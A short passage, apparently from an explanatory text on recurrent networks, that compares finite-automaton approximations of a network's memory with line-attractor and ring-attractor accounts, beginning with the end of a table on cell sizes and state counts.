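| 0.25 | 80 | one cell | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 200 | three cells | 3 |

With 20 states, the word has no effect on the automaton, however often it occurs. With 200 states, the automaton represents this word's effect exactly, but it would still round the effect of a word that adds 0.17 to 0.2. Finer cells reduce such errors but require more states. The line attractor account requires only one score per word and the eigenvalue that determines how slowly the total fades.

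A finite automaton can still describe what such a network remembers in the long run. For example, an approximate ring attractor with eight stable points can hold many angles for a few hundred steps. Without further input, it eventually settles at one of the eight points, and an automaton with eight states describes these exactly.
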